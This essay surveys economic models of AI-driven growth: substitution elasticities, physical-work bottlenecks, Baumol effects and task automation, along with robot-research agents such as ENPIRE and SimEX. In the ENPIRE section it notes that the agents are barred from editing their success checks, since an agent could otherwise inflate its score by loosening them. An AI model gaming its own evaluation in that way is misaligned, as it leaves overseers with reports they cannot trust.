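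In one version of this economy, $\sigma$ starts above 10 and output still levels off at about 2.3 times its initial value. That version requires an elasticity of 44 between accounting and bricklaying, which is absurdly high for real customers. In another version, where accounting needs very little physical work, output rises 50-fold before it levels off. The example shows that a high $\sigma$ today doesn't rule out a low ceiling on output, but it gives no reason to expect any particular ceiling.

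A simpler reason to distrust a constant $\sigma$ above 1 is that the formula then allows output with no physical work. If $N$ is zero, $Y$ is still positive and grows in proportion to $R$. But software alone can't roof a house, however much of it there is, so substitution has to become harder at some point. An economy could perhaps grow several times larger before reaching that point.

Detailed models of the economy also tend to use low elasticities of substitution. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* cites an influential calibration with an elasticity of 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from, 0.5 between a firm's own labor and capital and the inputs it buys in, and 0.001 between different bought-in inputs. These values probably fit short periods best, when firms must use their existing products and equipment. Over ten years firms can redesign both, so the relevant elasticity for AI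 is likely higher, though how much higher is unclear.

### Why returns to intelligence might level off

Kording and Marinescu start from the opposite assumption to Barnett's. In their model, one sector produces "intelligence", meaning everything that people or AI can do virtually, and another produces physical output. Each sector has its own capital and its own workers, workers move freely between the two, and a second constant-elasticity function combines the results:

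$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$P$ is physical output, $I$ is intelligence output, and $\tau$ is the weight on physical output. AI can easily replace people in the intelligence sector but not at all in the physical sector.

The mathematics of the ceiling is the same as before. Körding and Marinescu expect a ceiling because intelligence directs what they call effectors, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator, and better direction reduces waste. Once there is almost no waste left, more intelligence has almost nothing to improve. In a shorter article, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare this to baseball, where an infinitely intelligent batter would still miss balls that are too fast or out of reach.

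Their baseline $\sigma$ is 0.6. They acknowledge that no direct measurement exists, so they use the elasticity between capital and labor in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labor more like intelligence. The analogy is loose, because much factory labor is physical and much capital, such as software, isn't. It is no better than Barnett's comparison with skilled and unskilled labor, and the two analogies put $\sigma$ on opposite sides of 1. Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, calls $\sigma$ the key parameter that nobody is measuring.

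They also cite historical evidence that returns to intelligence fall. Research productivity has declined by 8–10% a year, so it takes ever more researchers to sustain the same growth. Computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at their peak, even though computing became much cheaper. In a US survey from late 2024, generative AI saved workers 1.4% of their time on average. This evidence is consistent with saturation, but also with slow adoption or with technology that could do only a small part of the work. The 2024 figure in particular is weak evidence about systems that can complete a day's work on their own.

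The ceiling on output can be high. The baseline value of $\tau$ is only 0.20. With a physical weight of 0.20 and a $\sigma$ of 0.6, the ceiling formula gives a limit of about 11 times current output, even before any workers move. With a physical weight of 0.40, the limit would be about 4 times current output, and with Barnett's 0.66, about 1.9 times. The transformation is bounded in Kording and Marinescu's model, as they say, but a limit of about 11 times current output is compatible with Barnett's tenfold increase.

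### Wages on the way to the ceiling

The paper is mostly about wages, which AI can both raise and lower. As AI takes over more intelligence tasks, cheap intelligence raises wages by making each physical worker more valuable. For instance, a restaurant gets more value from each cook when AI handles its marketing and food purchasing. But people who have lost computer work also move into physical jobs, and this lowers wages because more workers have to share a limited stock of tools, vehicles and buildings.

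In the baseline simulation, the first force is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall. Because of crowding, doubling the physical workforce from 30% to 60% of all workers raises physical output by only about 40% with the baseline settings. This is also a reason to doubt Barnett's simpler treatment, in which each worker who moves into physical work adds as much as the last.

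The fall in wages depends heavily on assumptions. Kording and Marinescu chose $\tau$ and the weight on capital in the physical sector "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". When they raise $\tau$ to 0.35, wages rise throughout. A physical share of wages near 40% would suggest a $\tau$ of at least 0.35, so the late fall may well disappear with more realistic settings. The baseline also keeps the amount of AI fixed while AI takes over more tasks. If AI capital instead doubles every 24 months, wages rise without falling, and if it doubles every six months, they rise quickly and then level off. Doubling the stock of physical capital also helps wages.

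A higher $\sigma$ raises output but lowers late-stage wages. If customers will accept a chatbot in place of a person behind a counter, output can grow more, but workers who moved to counter jobs lose their protection from automation. Wages after full automation of intelligence tasks are higher than before automation began if $\sigma = 0.5$, but much lower if $\sigma = 0.9$.

### What economists assume for the next few years

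More recent models mostly set $\sigma$ below 1. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, set it to 0.5 across tasks. They base that value on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates fall both below and above 1. Jones and Tonetti also set the elasticity among tasks below 1.

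Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and that robotics doesn't advance rapidly. US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in their modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme scenario. Even in the extreme scenario, AI does a little less than half of today's cognitive work by 2030. So much of the gap between 32% and the ceilings above comes from cognitive work that AI hasn't yet taken over, rather than from a shortage of physical labor. But growth in that scenario reaches 15% a year by 2030, so $\sigma$ could start to matter a lot soon afterward.

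In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations end up 34% higher, reflecting the scarcity of physical work. Kording and Marinescu's model rules out such a gap because it assumes workers can move freely between sectors. But an office worker can't quickly become an electrician, so for some years higher pay for physical work is more plausible than workers crowding into it.

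*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also treats physical action and thinking as complements, but in its model machines perform the actions and either people or AI supply the instructions. AI can then operate any existing machine, including a robot, so machines are the scarce input, not human hands. On this view, complementarity doesn't protect physical workers once capable robots are available, even though physical production still limits output.

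### Ways around the limit

People could replace some physical services with virtual ones, which would reduce the share of output that needs physical work. A video appointment can replace a visit to a clinic, and a good AI tutor might replace some hours in a classroom. If the physical share of wages fell from 40% to 30%, the ceiling at $\sigma = 0.5$ would rise from 2.5 to about 3.3. Judging by virtual schooling, people probably won't accept such substitutes everywhere. Kording and Marinescu also suggest that governments might tax virtual substitutes for a time to support wages, which would keep the ceiling lower.

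AI could also get more output from existing workers and machines by scheduling deliveries better, predicting breakdowns or reducing scrap. Because the ceiling is proportional to $N$, getting 20% more from the same workers and machines would raise it by 20%. Körding and Marinescu expect such gains but think that mechanical constraints, safety and the need to keep the stages of a production line synchronized will limit them. Adding new capacity is slower. They put the average time to complete a manufacturing construction project worth more than $100 million at 25.6 months.

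The third possibility is for AI to direct people doing manual work, as with the plumber who follows instructions from a phone. Its value depends on how much better the best workers are than typical ones, since expert advice could bring many people closer to the level of the best. If output per worker follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25% of the average, raising everyone to two standard deviations above the average would add 50%. In the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, David Manheim objected that assuming a bell curve rules out the possibility that the best workers are many times better than average, in which case AI direction could add far more. Benjamin Todd replied that the studies he had seen usually found a bell curve, even when they tried to measure output objectively. Todd is probably right about most manual work, because there are limits to how much speed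 and strength vary. The differences could be larger in trades that involve a lot of diagnosis, where an expert can avoid hours of wasted labor. But 50% is optimistic, because advice can't give a novice the manual skill that comes from practice.

These gains multiply, so with physical work at 40% of wages and $\sigma$ at 0.5, a 20% gain from planning and a 50% gain from directing workers would raise the ceiling from 2.5 to 4.5 times today's output, before anyone changed jobs. This increase would require no progress in robotics, but it would take years because firms would have to reorganize how they work. The estimate also assumes optimistic values for both gains.

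These calculations all hold the amount of physical labor roughly fixed. Kording and Marinescu defend this by comparing prices. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 over three decades, whereas the price of having AI do a given task currently halves about every six months. A reader of Kording's newsletter objected that if robots mainly need more intelligence rather than better hardware, sufficiently capable AI should speed up robotics too. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* goes further, arguing that AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work because the machinery it would need is relatively straightforward to build. Kording and Marinescu reply that their two sectors could be relabelled as the tasks machines can do and the tasks that still need people. The equations would stay the same, but the human share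 would shrink as robots improved, and the ceiling on output would rise with each task they took over.

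## How long-run growth depends on when physical work is automated

The ceilings above come from a one-time change in which computer work becomes abundant and physical work stays as it is. Over several decades, machines will also take over some physical work, and each task they take over raises the ceiling. Long-run growth therefore depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that still need people. Forecasts of annual growth range from 2.5% in 2075 to at least 30% by 2040, mostly because of different assumptions about that speed.

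### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while the share of slow-improving industries, perhaps including many services, grows. This pattern is called Baumol's cost disease. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude from it that essential work that is hard to improve can hold back growth, no matter how much everything else improves.

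Suppose people spend half their money on the products of computer work and half on the products of physical work. Productivity rises 20% a year in computer work and 1% a year in physical work, workers can move freely between the two, and the elasticity of substitution between their products is 0.5. As the products of computer work get cheaper, people buy more of them but spend less on them in total. Total output grows at roughly the average of the two rates of productivity growth, weighted by spending.

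| Year | Share of spending on computer work | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 30% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 15% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 7% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.2% |

After 50 years people are about 6.4 times as rich as at the start, compared with 1.6 times if both kinds of work had improved by 1% a year. Most of the gain from the fast sector comes in the first 20 years, and growth then settles close to the rate of the slow sector.

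Computers have followed this pattern. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

Growth slows in the example because the split between the two kinds of work is fixed. In real economies, machines take over tasks from the slow sector, and those tasks then improve as fast as machines do. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth can stay steady indefinitely, and workers can keep about two thirds of all income even as they do fewer and fewer tasks. This may be why US income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the internal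 combustion engine and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that all those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%.

### Why growth accelerates slowly when tasks are weak links

Jones and Tonetti use the same idea to explain past growth and forecast future growth. In their model, output depends on a long, fixed list of tasks. Firms do each task with either people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution among tasks is 0.3, which makes every task essential. A task that machines can't yet do is a weak link, because it limits the output of everything that depends on it.

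At the moment a firm switches a task to machines, the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti write productivity growth, meaning growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain, as

$$g = (z + h) + s_K\,(m - h)$$

Here $h$ is how fast people get better at their tasks, $m$ is how fast machines do, $z$ covers all other sources, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income.

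Estimating these terms requires knowing how many tasks machines took over in each decade. This data came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed the essential tasks of each industry and then estimated how far firms had automated each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

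As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on those that are left, which makes labor look more productive. With an elasticity of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% a year should raise measured labor productivity by about 2.4% a year. It actually rose by 2.3%, which implies that people did not get better at their tasks, with $z + h$ at about −0.1%. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With a capital share of 0.35, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches the observed rate.

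Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did that year, even with the machines improving just as fast as they did. If this is right, a robot that welds faster matters much less for growth than a robot that can do something no machine could do before.

These estimates are fragile. If the true automation rate was half the rate ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimated role of automation has also changed between versions. In January 2026, freezing the list of tasks eliminated essentially all productivity growth. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) put automation's share of past growth at around half, and in March the figure was 87%.

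For their forecast, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the model. Firms spend part of their output on research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the slow scenario, machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business. In the fast scenario, machines everywhere improve at the rate seen in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

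| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate at the start | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | About 4% a year |
| Time to halve the remaining tasks at that rate | 41 years | 17 years |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Gain over a constant 2% trend | 13% by 2060 | Unlimited before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The best-known numbers for the slow scenario come from the January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti, in which output is 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13%, probably because the estimated advantage of machines over people had shrunk. Even 13% looks too high. If growth rises evenly from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, output is only about 7% above trend in 2060 and doesn't reach 13% until the 2070s. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, slides from May 2026)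 raises the numbers slightly, with 15% in place of 13% and faster growth in the fast scenario. None of these revisions changes the basic result that the gains are small for decades if automation continues at its historical pace.

Acceleration is slow because the loop has to work through the weak links. Once machines do most tasks, making them better adds little to output until they can also do more of the rest. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the loop in a single number:

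$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

$x$ is the automation rate, $\sigma$ is the elasticity among tasks, and $g_Y$ is the current growth of total output, about 3% including population growth. If $\Phi$ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. With $h$ at 0.5%, $\Phi$ is about 1 in the slow scenario (0.95 in the full calculation) and about 2 in the fast one. Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios comes from $x$.

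Anthropic estimates that robots become able to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year, which is close to the automation rate in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario. Anthropic's figure measures what robots can do, while Jones and Tonetti's measures what firms have automated. Still, the similarity suggests that if robotics continues at its past pace, physical work alone would be enough to keep the economy near the slow path.

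Jones and Tonetti also ask what happens if machines can never do some tasks. Their examples of work that seems likely to stay human for several decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class, all of which need someone in the room. If machines could do unlimited amounts of 95% of tasks but never did the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at that 5%, perhaps 0.5% a year. In the slow scenario, the path with these permanent weak links looks the same as the path with full automation for the next 75 years.

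The elasticity of 0.3 is lower than the 0.5 that other economists use in similar models. Jones and Tonetti take it from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for labor, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that these values overstate the elasticity among tasks, because firms in the data could also change which tasks they automated. The argument is fair, but 0.3 is at the pessimistic end, and a later version appears to use 0.2.

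### Whether the past is a good guide

Both scenarios extrapolate from earlier kinds of automation, and general-purpose AI might not follow that pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives one reason. In the model, research improves machines in a fixed way across all tasks, whereas real companies direct research at whatever is holding them back. If computer work became nearly free, a robot that could do plumbing would be worth far more than it is now, and companies would put more money and researchers into building one.

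*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a related effect in a model where machines improve by accumulating data. When tasks are complements, more capital goes to the tasks with little data, and automation keeps rising. This is encouraging for robotics, since physical tasks have little data. Progress could still be slow, because recording a person doing a physical task, such as folding laundry, takes as long as the task itself.

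Coey also doubts that AI will leave the process of discovery unchanged, since it could help scientists find and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, and they set the parameter for this to −2. If AI moved it to −1, $\Phi$ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, which is enough for growth to explode eventually. Nobody knows whether AI will have an effect that large, but the slow scenario is close to the threshold for explosive growth.

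Adding digital workers to the model, as Coey suggests, helps less with physical tasks. Digital workers can make up for slow growth in the number of accountants, but they can't do a roofer's job until they have a robot to control.

The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. It argues that the historical trend in automation reflects machines that each did one job. On this view, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what a system learned on one task began to help with others, but this has hardly affected economic data that end between 2017 and 2023. If engineers had to automate tasks one at a time, many difficult tasks would remain for a long time, but a general-purpose robot could take over many of them at once. The blog expects such robots around 2030, after which growth would be limited by things like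 energy.

The blog is right that the elasticity stops mattering for labor once no essential task needs a person, and that nearly all of its disagreement with Jones is about when robots will get that good. Its evidence that this will happen by 2030 is much weaker. It cites measurements by the research organization METR showing that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, and predicts that physical tasks will follow. But METR measured computer tasks, and robots' skills still transfer poorly to new places and objects. Robots therefore seem unlikely to match a typical person at nearly everything by 2030, though an automation rate well above 2% a year seems quite plausible.

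*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

### Work that growth can't do without

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, but Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, does not. He supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that people know how to do all valuable work with enough computing power (compute). He then divides work into two kinds.

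- **Bottleneck work** is work without which output can't keep growing. If output grows without limit, either the amount of this work must also grow without limit or an extra unit of it must become infinitely valuable. Restrepo's likely examples include producing energy, feeding and housing people, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science.
- **Supplementary work** can stay fixed while the economy keeps growing, without its price rising excessively. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

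Growth can continue even if people do all the supplementary work forever. A hotel guest may prefer a human receptionist, but the economy doesn't need ever more receptionists to grow. Some of the jobs that people will never want machines to do may therefore not limit anything else, which partly answers the worry about permanent weak links. The worry remains stronger for physical work, because most of Restrepo's bottlenecks involve a lot of it.

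He proves that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. If only people could do some of it, the amount of that work done would stay fixed while everything else expanded, so each extra unit would become more valuable. At some point it would be worth using even a huge amount of compute to do it. Output then grows at the same rate as compute, and labor's share of income falls toward zero, although total wages are higher than before AGI.

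Restrepo's proof covers physical work by assuming that computers can control suitable machines when they need to, and he treats compute as a bundle that includes the energy to run them. His result therefore describes where the economy ends up once robots are capable enough, but gives almost no indication of how long that takes.

He compares two ways automation could proceed. If AI methods exist but compute is scarce, machines take over work gradually and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful but methods are missing, each breakthrough can change a labor market suddenly. Workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears once machines can do the last of those tasks. Robotics currently looks more like the second case, so an electrician's pay might rise for years and then fall sharply.

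### Where the 11.5 and 92 years come from

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives a numerical example of this economy in which physical work requires much more compute than computer work. In the example, AI can do all computer work after about 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92.

The dates follow from a short calculation. One hour of human computer work takes $10^{14}$ operations to replace, and one hour of physical work takes $10^{21}$, ten million times as many. People supply $10^9$ hours of work a year. The economy starts with $10^{22}$ operations a year, and this grows by about 22% annually. A kind of work becomes automatable when total compute is enough to replace all those hours:

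$$t = \frac{\ln(\alpha L / Q_0)}{g}$$

The time until there is enough compute to automate a type of work is $t = \ln(\alpha L/Q_0)/g$, where $\alpha$ is the compute needed per hour of work, $L$ is the number of hours, $Q_0$ is the initial compute, and $g$ is its continuous annual growth rate, here 0.2. Computer work needs $10^{23}$ operations a year, which is ten times the initial amount, so it takes $\ln(10)/0.2 \approx 11.5$ years. Physical work needs $10^{30}$, which is $10^8$ times the initial amount, so it takes $\ln(10^8)/0.2 \approx 92$ years.

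The delay between the two dates, about 81 years, depends only on the gap in compute requirements and on how fast compute grows. Bara bases the gap on estimates of $10^{11}$ to $10^{13}$ operations a second for language models and $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ for robot control. Those ranges allow a ratio anywhere from a hundred to ten million, and he uses the largest. His growth rate is also low compared with figures Restrepo cites, which imply that total computing capacity grew by about 54% a year between 2007 and 2023.

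| Physical work costs this many times more compute | Delay if compute grows 22% a year | 54% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 81 years | 37 years | 23 years |
| 100,000 | 58 years | 27 years | 17 years |
| 100 | 23 years | 11 years | 7 years |

Bara also assumes that the compute needed for each task stays fixed, but better algorithms would reduce it. If the compute needed for physical tasks halved every year, AI could do all physical work after about 21 years, even with his other assumptions.

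Bara also uses units inconsistently, giving $10^{22}$ as the world's AI capacity per second in one place and as the amount per year in the example. If the per-second figure is right, yearly compute is more than 30 million times larger, and the time until physical work is automated falls from 92 years to about 6. But his labor supply is equivalent to only half a million full-time workers. With 150 million workers, the time would rise to about 34 years.

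The example shows that a large cost gap can cause a long delay, and that the delay shrinks quickly when compute grows faster, but the 92 years shouldn't be used as a forecast. The example also leaves out what currently limits robots most, since extra compute doesn't by itself supply recordings of people doing physical tasks or hands that last for years.

Growth during the delay also depends on the elasticity. Bara sets it to 1 and gives each kind of work half the weight. With these values, if compute grows about 20% a year while physical work stays fixed, output grows about 10% a year, even though people still do all the physical work. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth would soon fall toward the rate at which physical work improves.

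### When discoveries need experiments

AI can also raise growth by producing new ideas, including ideas for better robots. In Restrepo's model, output growth rises from $g$, the growth rate of compute, to $g(1 + 1/\beta)$ once AI does all scientific work, where $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 20% a year and $\beta$ is 2, output grows by 30% a year instead of 20%.

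Explosive growth from automated research requires AI to do all the essential parts of science, many of which are physical. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a materials scientist has to make a sample before measuring it. Jones and Tonetti roughly account for this by assuming that research needs the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so the same weak links slow it down. Aghion and colleagues also find that such bottlenecks in research can prevent explosive growth.

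As AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking are likely to become the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Scientists can test some hypotheses by analyzing existing data instead of running physical experiments, and AI can speed up that analysis a great deal. Even if untested ideas pile up, discovery could still get faster, as long as scientists test the better ones.

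AI could make laboratories much more productive by choosing better experiments. Suppose a laboratory can run 50 experiments a month and one in ten gives a useful result. If AI raised that to three in ten, the laboratory would get three times as many useful results with the same staff and equipment. Perfect choices would give at most ten times the original number, and beyond that the laboratory would have to run more experiments or learn more from each one. Simulation can replace some physical experiments where it is accurate enough.

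Robotics research faces the same limit, because many ideas for better robots must be tested on real ones. The feedback loop from automation to new ideas is therefore likely to be slower for robots than for software, at least until robots can do more of the laboratory work.

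## AI agents that run robot experiments

A coding agent is an AI system that writes a program, runs it, reads the result and tries again, without a person directing each step. Several recent projects try to extend this approach from software to robotics by also automating the steps on the real robot, so that agents can run the whole development cycle.

The most thorough attempt is probably ENPIRE, which researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley released in June 2026. The name stands for its modules: environment (EN), policy improvement (PI), rollout (R) and evolution (E). Agents build the environment module with human help, then use the other modules on their own to improve a robot policy.

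### Making a task run unattended

Safeguards matter because nobody is there to intervene. The environment module starts with safety limits on where the robot's arms can go and how they can move. Breaking a limit ends the attempt as a failure and triggers a reset. The grippers also close with limited force, so a misaligned pin makes the robot stall instead of damaging something.

Next, the agents need a way to tell success from failure. A person records a few minutes of both and specifies how accurate and how fast the check has to be. An agent then writes a program that meets those targets. Xiao and colleagues describe a program for threading a zip tie that finds the strap and the head in images from two cameras, since a single view can be misleading, and tests whether the strap passes through the head. The check takes less than 150 milliseconds. For pin insertion, the program combines the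 camera image with the depth of the pin and the force on the arm.

Finally, the agents write a reset routine using existing tools for detecting objects, grasping them and planning movements. In one task, the robot plugs a graphics card into a motherboard. To reset the task, the robot finds the card, pulls it out, checks its grip from the force on the gripper's motor and carries the card back to a starting position.

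Resets often return the robot to just before the hardest part of the task. In pin insertion, for example, the reset routine picks up the pin and holds it over the hole, and then the policy takes over. This saves a lot of robot time, but the success rate covers only the insertion.

Once people are satisfied with the checks and resets, the agents can use them but not change them. Otherwise an agent could raise its score by making the success check more lenient.

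### From an idea to a trial

In the policy improvement module, an agent reads research papers, proposes a change and edits the training code. It can choose any method, including handwritten rules, imitation learning, reinforcement learning or a mix of these. For pin insertion, the agent was instructed to reach 50 successes in a row.

The rollout module runs the new policy on a real robot and records video, movements and scores. The full fleet has eight stations, each with two arms, its own cameras, one graphics processor and one agent. In the evolution module, the agents share their work through Git, a tool for tracking and combining changes to code. An agent that sees a promising result at another station can copy the change behind it or merge that change with its own.

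On their project page, Xiao and colleagues chart 86 ideas that agents tried on pin insertion in a little over three hours. Most didn't raise the team's average success rate. The best idea, which was to penalize the policy for straying too far from demonstrated movements, added 10.8 percentage points. Mixing demonstrations into the reinforcement learning data added 3.8 points, and halving the number of examples in each training step added 0.9.

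One version of the chart also shows a gain of 12.5 points labelled "Re-evaluate". If the label means what it seems to, measuring again changed the score more than any of the highlighted ideas did, so gains of a point or less could easily be noise.

Lessons from one task can help with the next. After the pin experiments, agents wrote a summary of what had worked. New agents that received the summary, but not the old data or policies, reached a high success rate at inserting graphics cards.

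### What ENPIRE achieved

The main tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), putting pins into holes 4 mm wide, inserting a graphics card, and picking up a cutting tool to trim a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate for the finished policies, but they count a task as a success if the robot completes it within eight tries.

This is a much easier standard than succeeding 99% of the time on the first try. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded with probability $p$ each time would need

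$$1-(1-p)^8 = 0.99$$

which gives a $p$ of only about 44%. The tries aren't actually independent, because the robot can see how the last one went and adjust, so its success rate on a single try could be higher or lower than that. Retries are fine when a pin misses a hole and the robot can simply try again. They are much less useful when a robot drops a glass.

The agents' results also depended heavily on whether they used a real robot or a simulation. Xiao and colleagues compared OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running Kimi K2.6. On simulated Push-T, Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took about twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real version. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to physical conditions that vary between attempts and between machines.

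There is little evidence on how ENPIRE compares with human researchers. On pin insertion, agents reached 100% success faster than a leading method in which people step in to correct the robot. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task, and the timing of the agents began only after people had helped build the environment.

### What more robots buy

Using eight robots and eight agents instead of one of each made research on Push-T only about 2.5 times as fast. On pin insertion, the time to reach the target fell from more than 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes, a speed-up of about 2.3 times.

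This is partly because the robots spent less of their time moving. A robot sits idle while its agent reads logs, writes code, fixes bugs or waits for the language model to respond. In a larger team, each agent also spends more time summarizing what the others have done.

Larger teams also use disproportionately many tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write and that companies charge for. Token use per minute grew roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. As teams grew, the total number of tokens needed to get a successful policy rose much faster than the time needed fell. A laboratory can get results sooner by adding agents, but each additional hour saved costs more.

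A third reason is probably that research is partly sequential. Eight agents can test eight ideas at once, but an idea that builds on the result of another can't be tested until that result is in. Many of the ideas tested in parallel also fail.

Adding robots seems to help more when they all supply data to train one policy than when they test competing ideas. *SOP* (2026) describes a system that pools data this way but has no research agents. Robots restocking grocery shelves sent data from their attempts to a central computer, which kept training a shared policy and sent back updates within seconds or tens of seconds. People stepped in to correct mistakes. The table compares how long each system took to reach its target.

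| System and task | Robots | Time to target | Overall speed-up | Speed-up per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE, Push-T | 1 to 8 | About 5 hours to 2 hours | 2.5 | 1.36 |
| ENPIRE, pin insertion | 1 to 8 | Over 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes | About 2.3 | 1.31 |
| SOP, grocery restocking | 1 to 4 | 174 minutes to 72 minutes | 2.4 | 1.56 |

SOP gained about as much from using four robots as ENPIRE did from using eight. The comparison is rough because the tasks and targets differ (SOP's target was 80% success). SOP also used a fixed training method, while ENPIRE's agents searched for better methods. That search is harder to split up but could help with later tasks.

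If ENPIRE's speed-up per doubling stayed the same, making research ten times as fast would take between 190 and 370 robots. This range is rough because it extrapolates from two tasks and at most eight robots. Some of the robots' idle time also looks avoidable. Faster language models would reduce it, and an agent could queue up several experiments before stopping to analyze them.

Much larger fleets can at least work together. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained a shared policy on successful attempts by up to 96 robots, using the failed attempts to decide which successes to emphasize. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on robots that hadn't collected any of the training data. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. The experiment kept collection time per robot fixed, so larger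 fleets also collected more data. It therefore shows how more data improves the policy, but not how much sooner a larger fleet would reach a given success rate.

### Getting more from each real trial

Instead of buying more robots, researchers can reduce the number of trials they need to run on them. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), agents did most of their experiments in simulation. An agent first built a rough simulation of the robot's workspace from a photograph and a description of the objects. It then invented tasks for itself, looked for weaknesses and wrote programs for seeing and handling objects.

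The agent then got five trials on the real robot for each task. After each trial, it replayed the same movements in simulation and adjusted the simulator until the simulator reproduced what had gone wrong. It then tested several possible fixes in simulation before choosing one for the next real trial.

The five trials took about ten minutes of robot time per task, not counting the agent's work in simulation. The resulting programs put plates into a container in 10 of 10 attempts, folded a towel in 8 of 10, and scanned and stowed two objects in 8 of 10. A method that went straight from simulation to the robot succeeded in only 2 of 30 attempts, so the real trials seem to have been essential.

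Hu and colleagues also built their own version of ENPIRE, which succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts. This is weak evidence about the original, because their version got only five trials per task, while ENPIRE's agents normally work on a robot for hours. But it suggests that trial and error on hardware is a poor strategy when robot time is very scarce.

Better general-purpose models improved the results without any change to the robot. In tests where a second simulator stood in for the real robot, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised success at barcode scanning from 67% to 82%. Agents may therefore already be more capable than the two failures on real Push-T suggest, since those involved models from the first half of 2026. The method also mattered, because the best competing method reached only 6% with GPT-6 Astra in the same tests.

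### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) directly tested how much faster AI makes the people who program robots, which ENPIRE and SimEX don't show. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, were randomly split into two teams of four. Each team had one day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

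The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect a laptop to its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write their own program for driving the robot, track its position, and detect the ball. Finally, they had to write a program that would make the robot fetch the ball with nobody steering.

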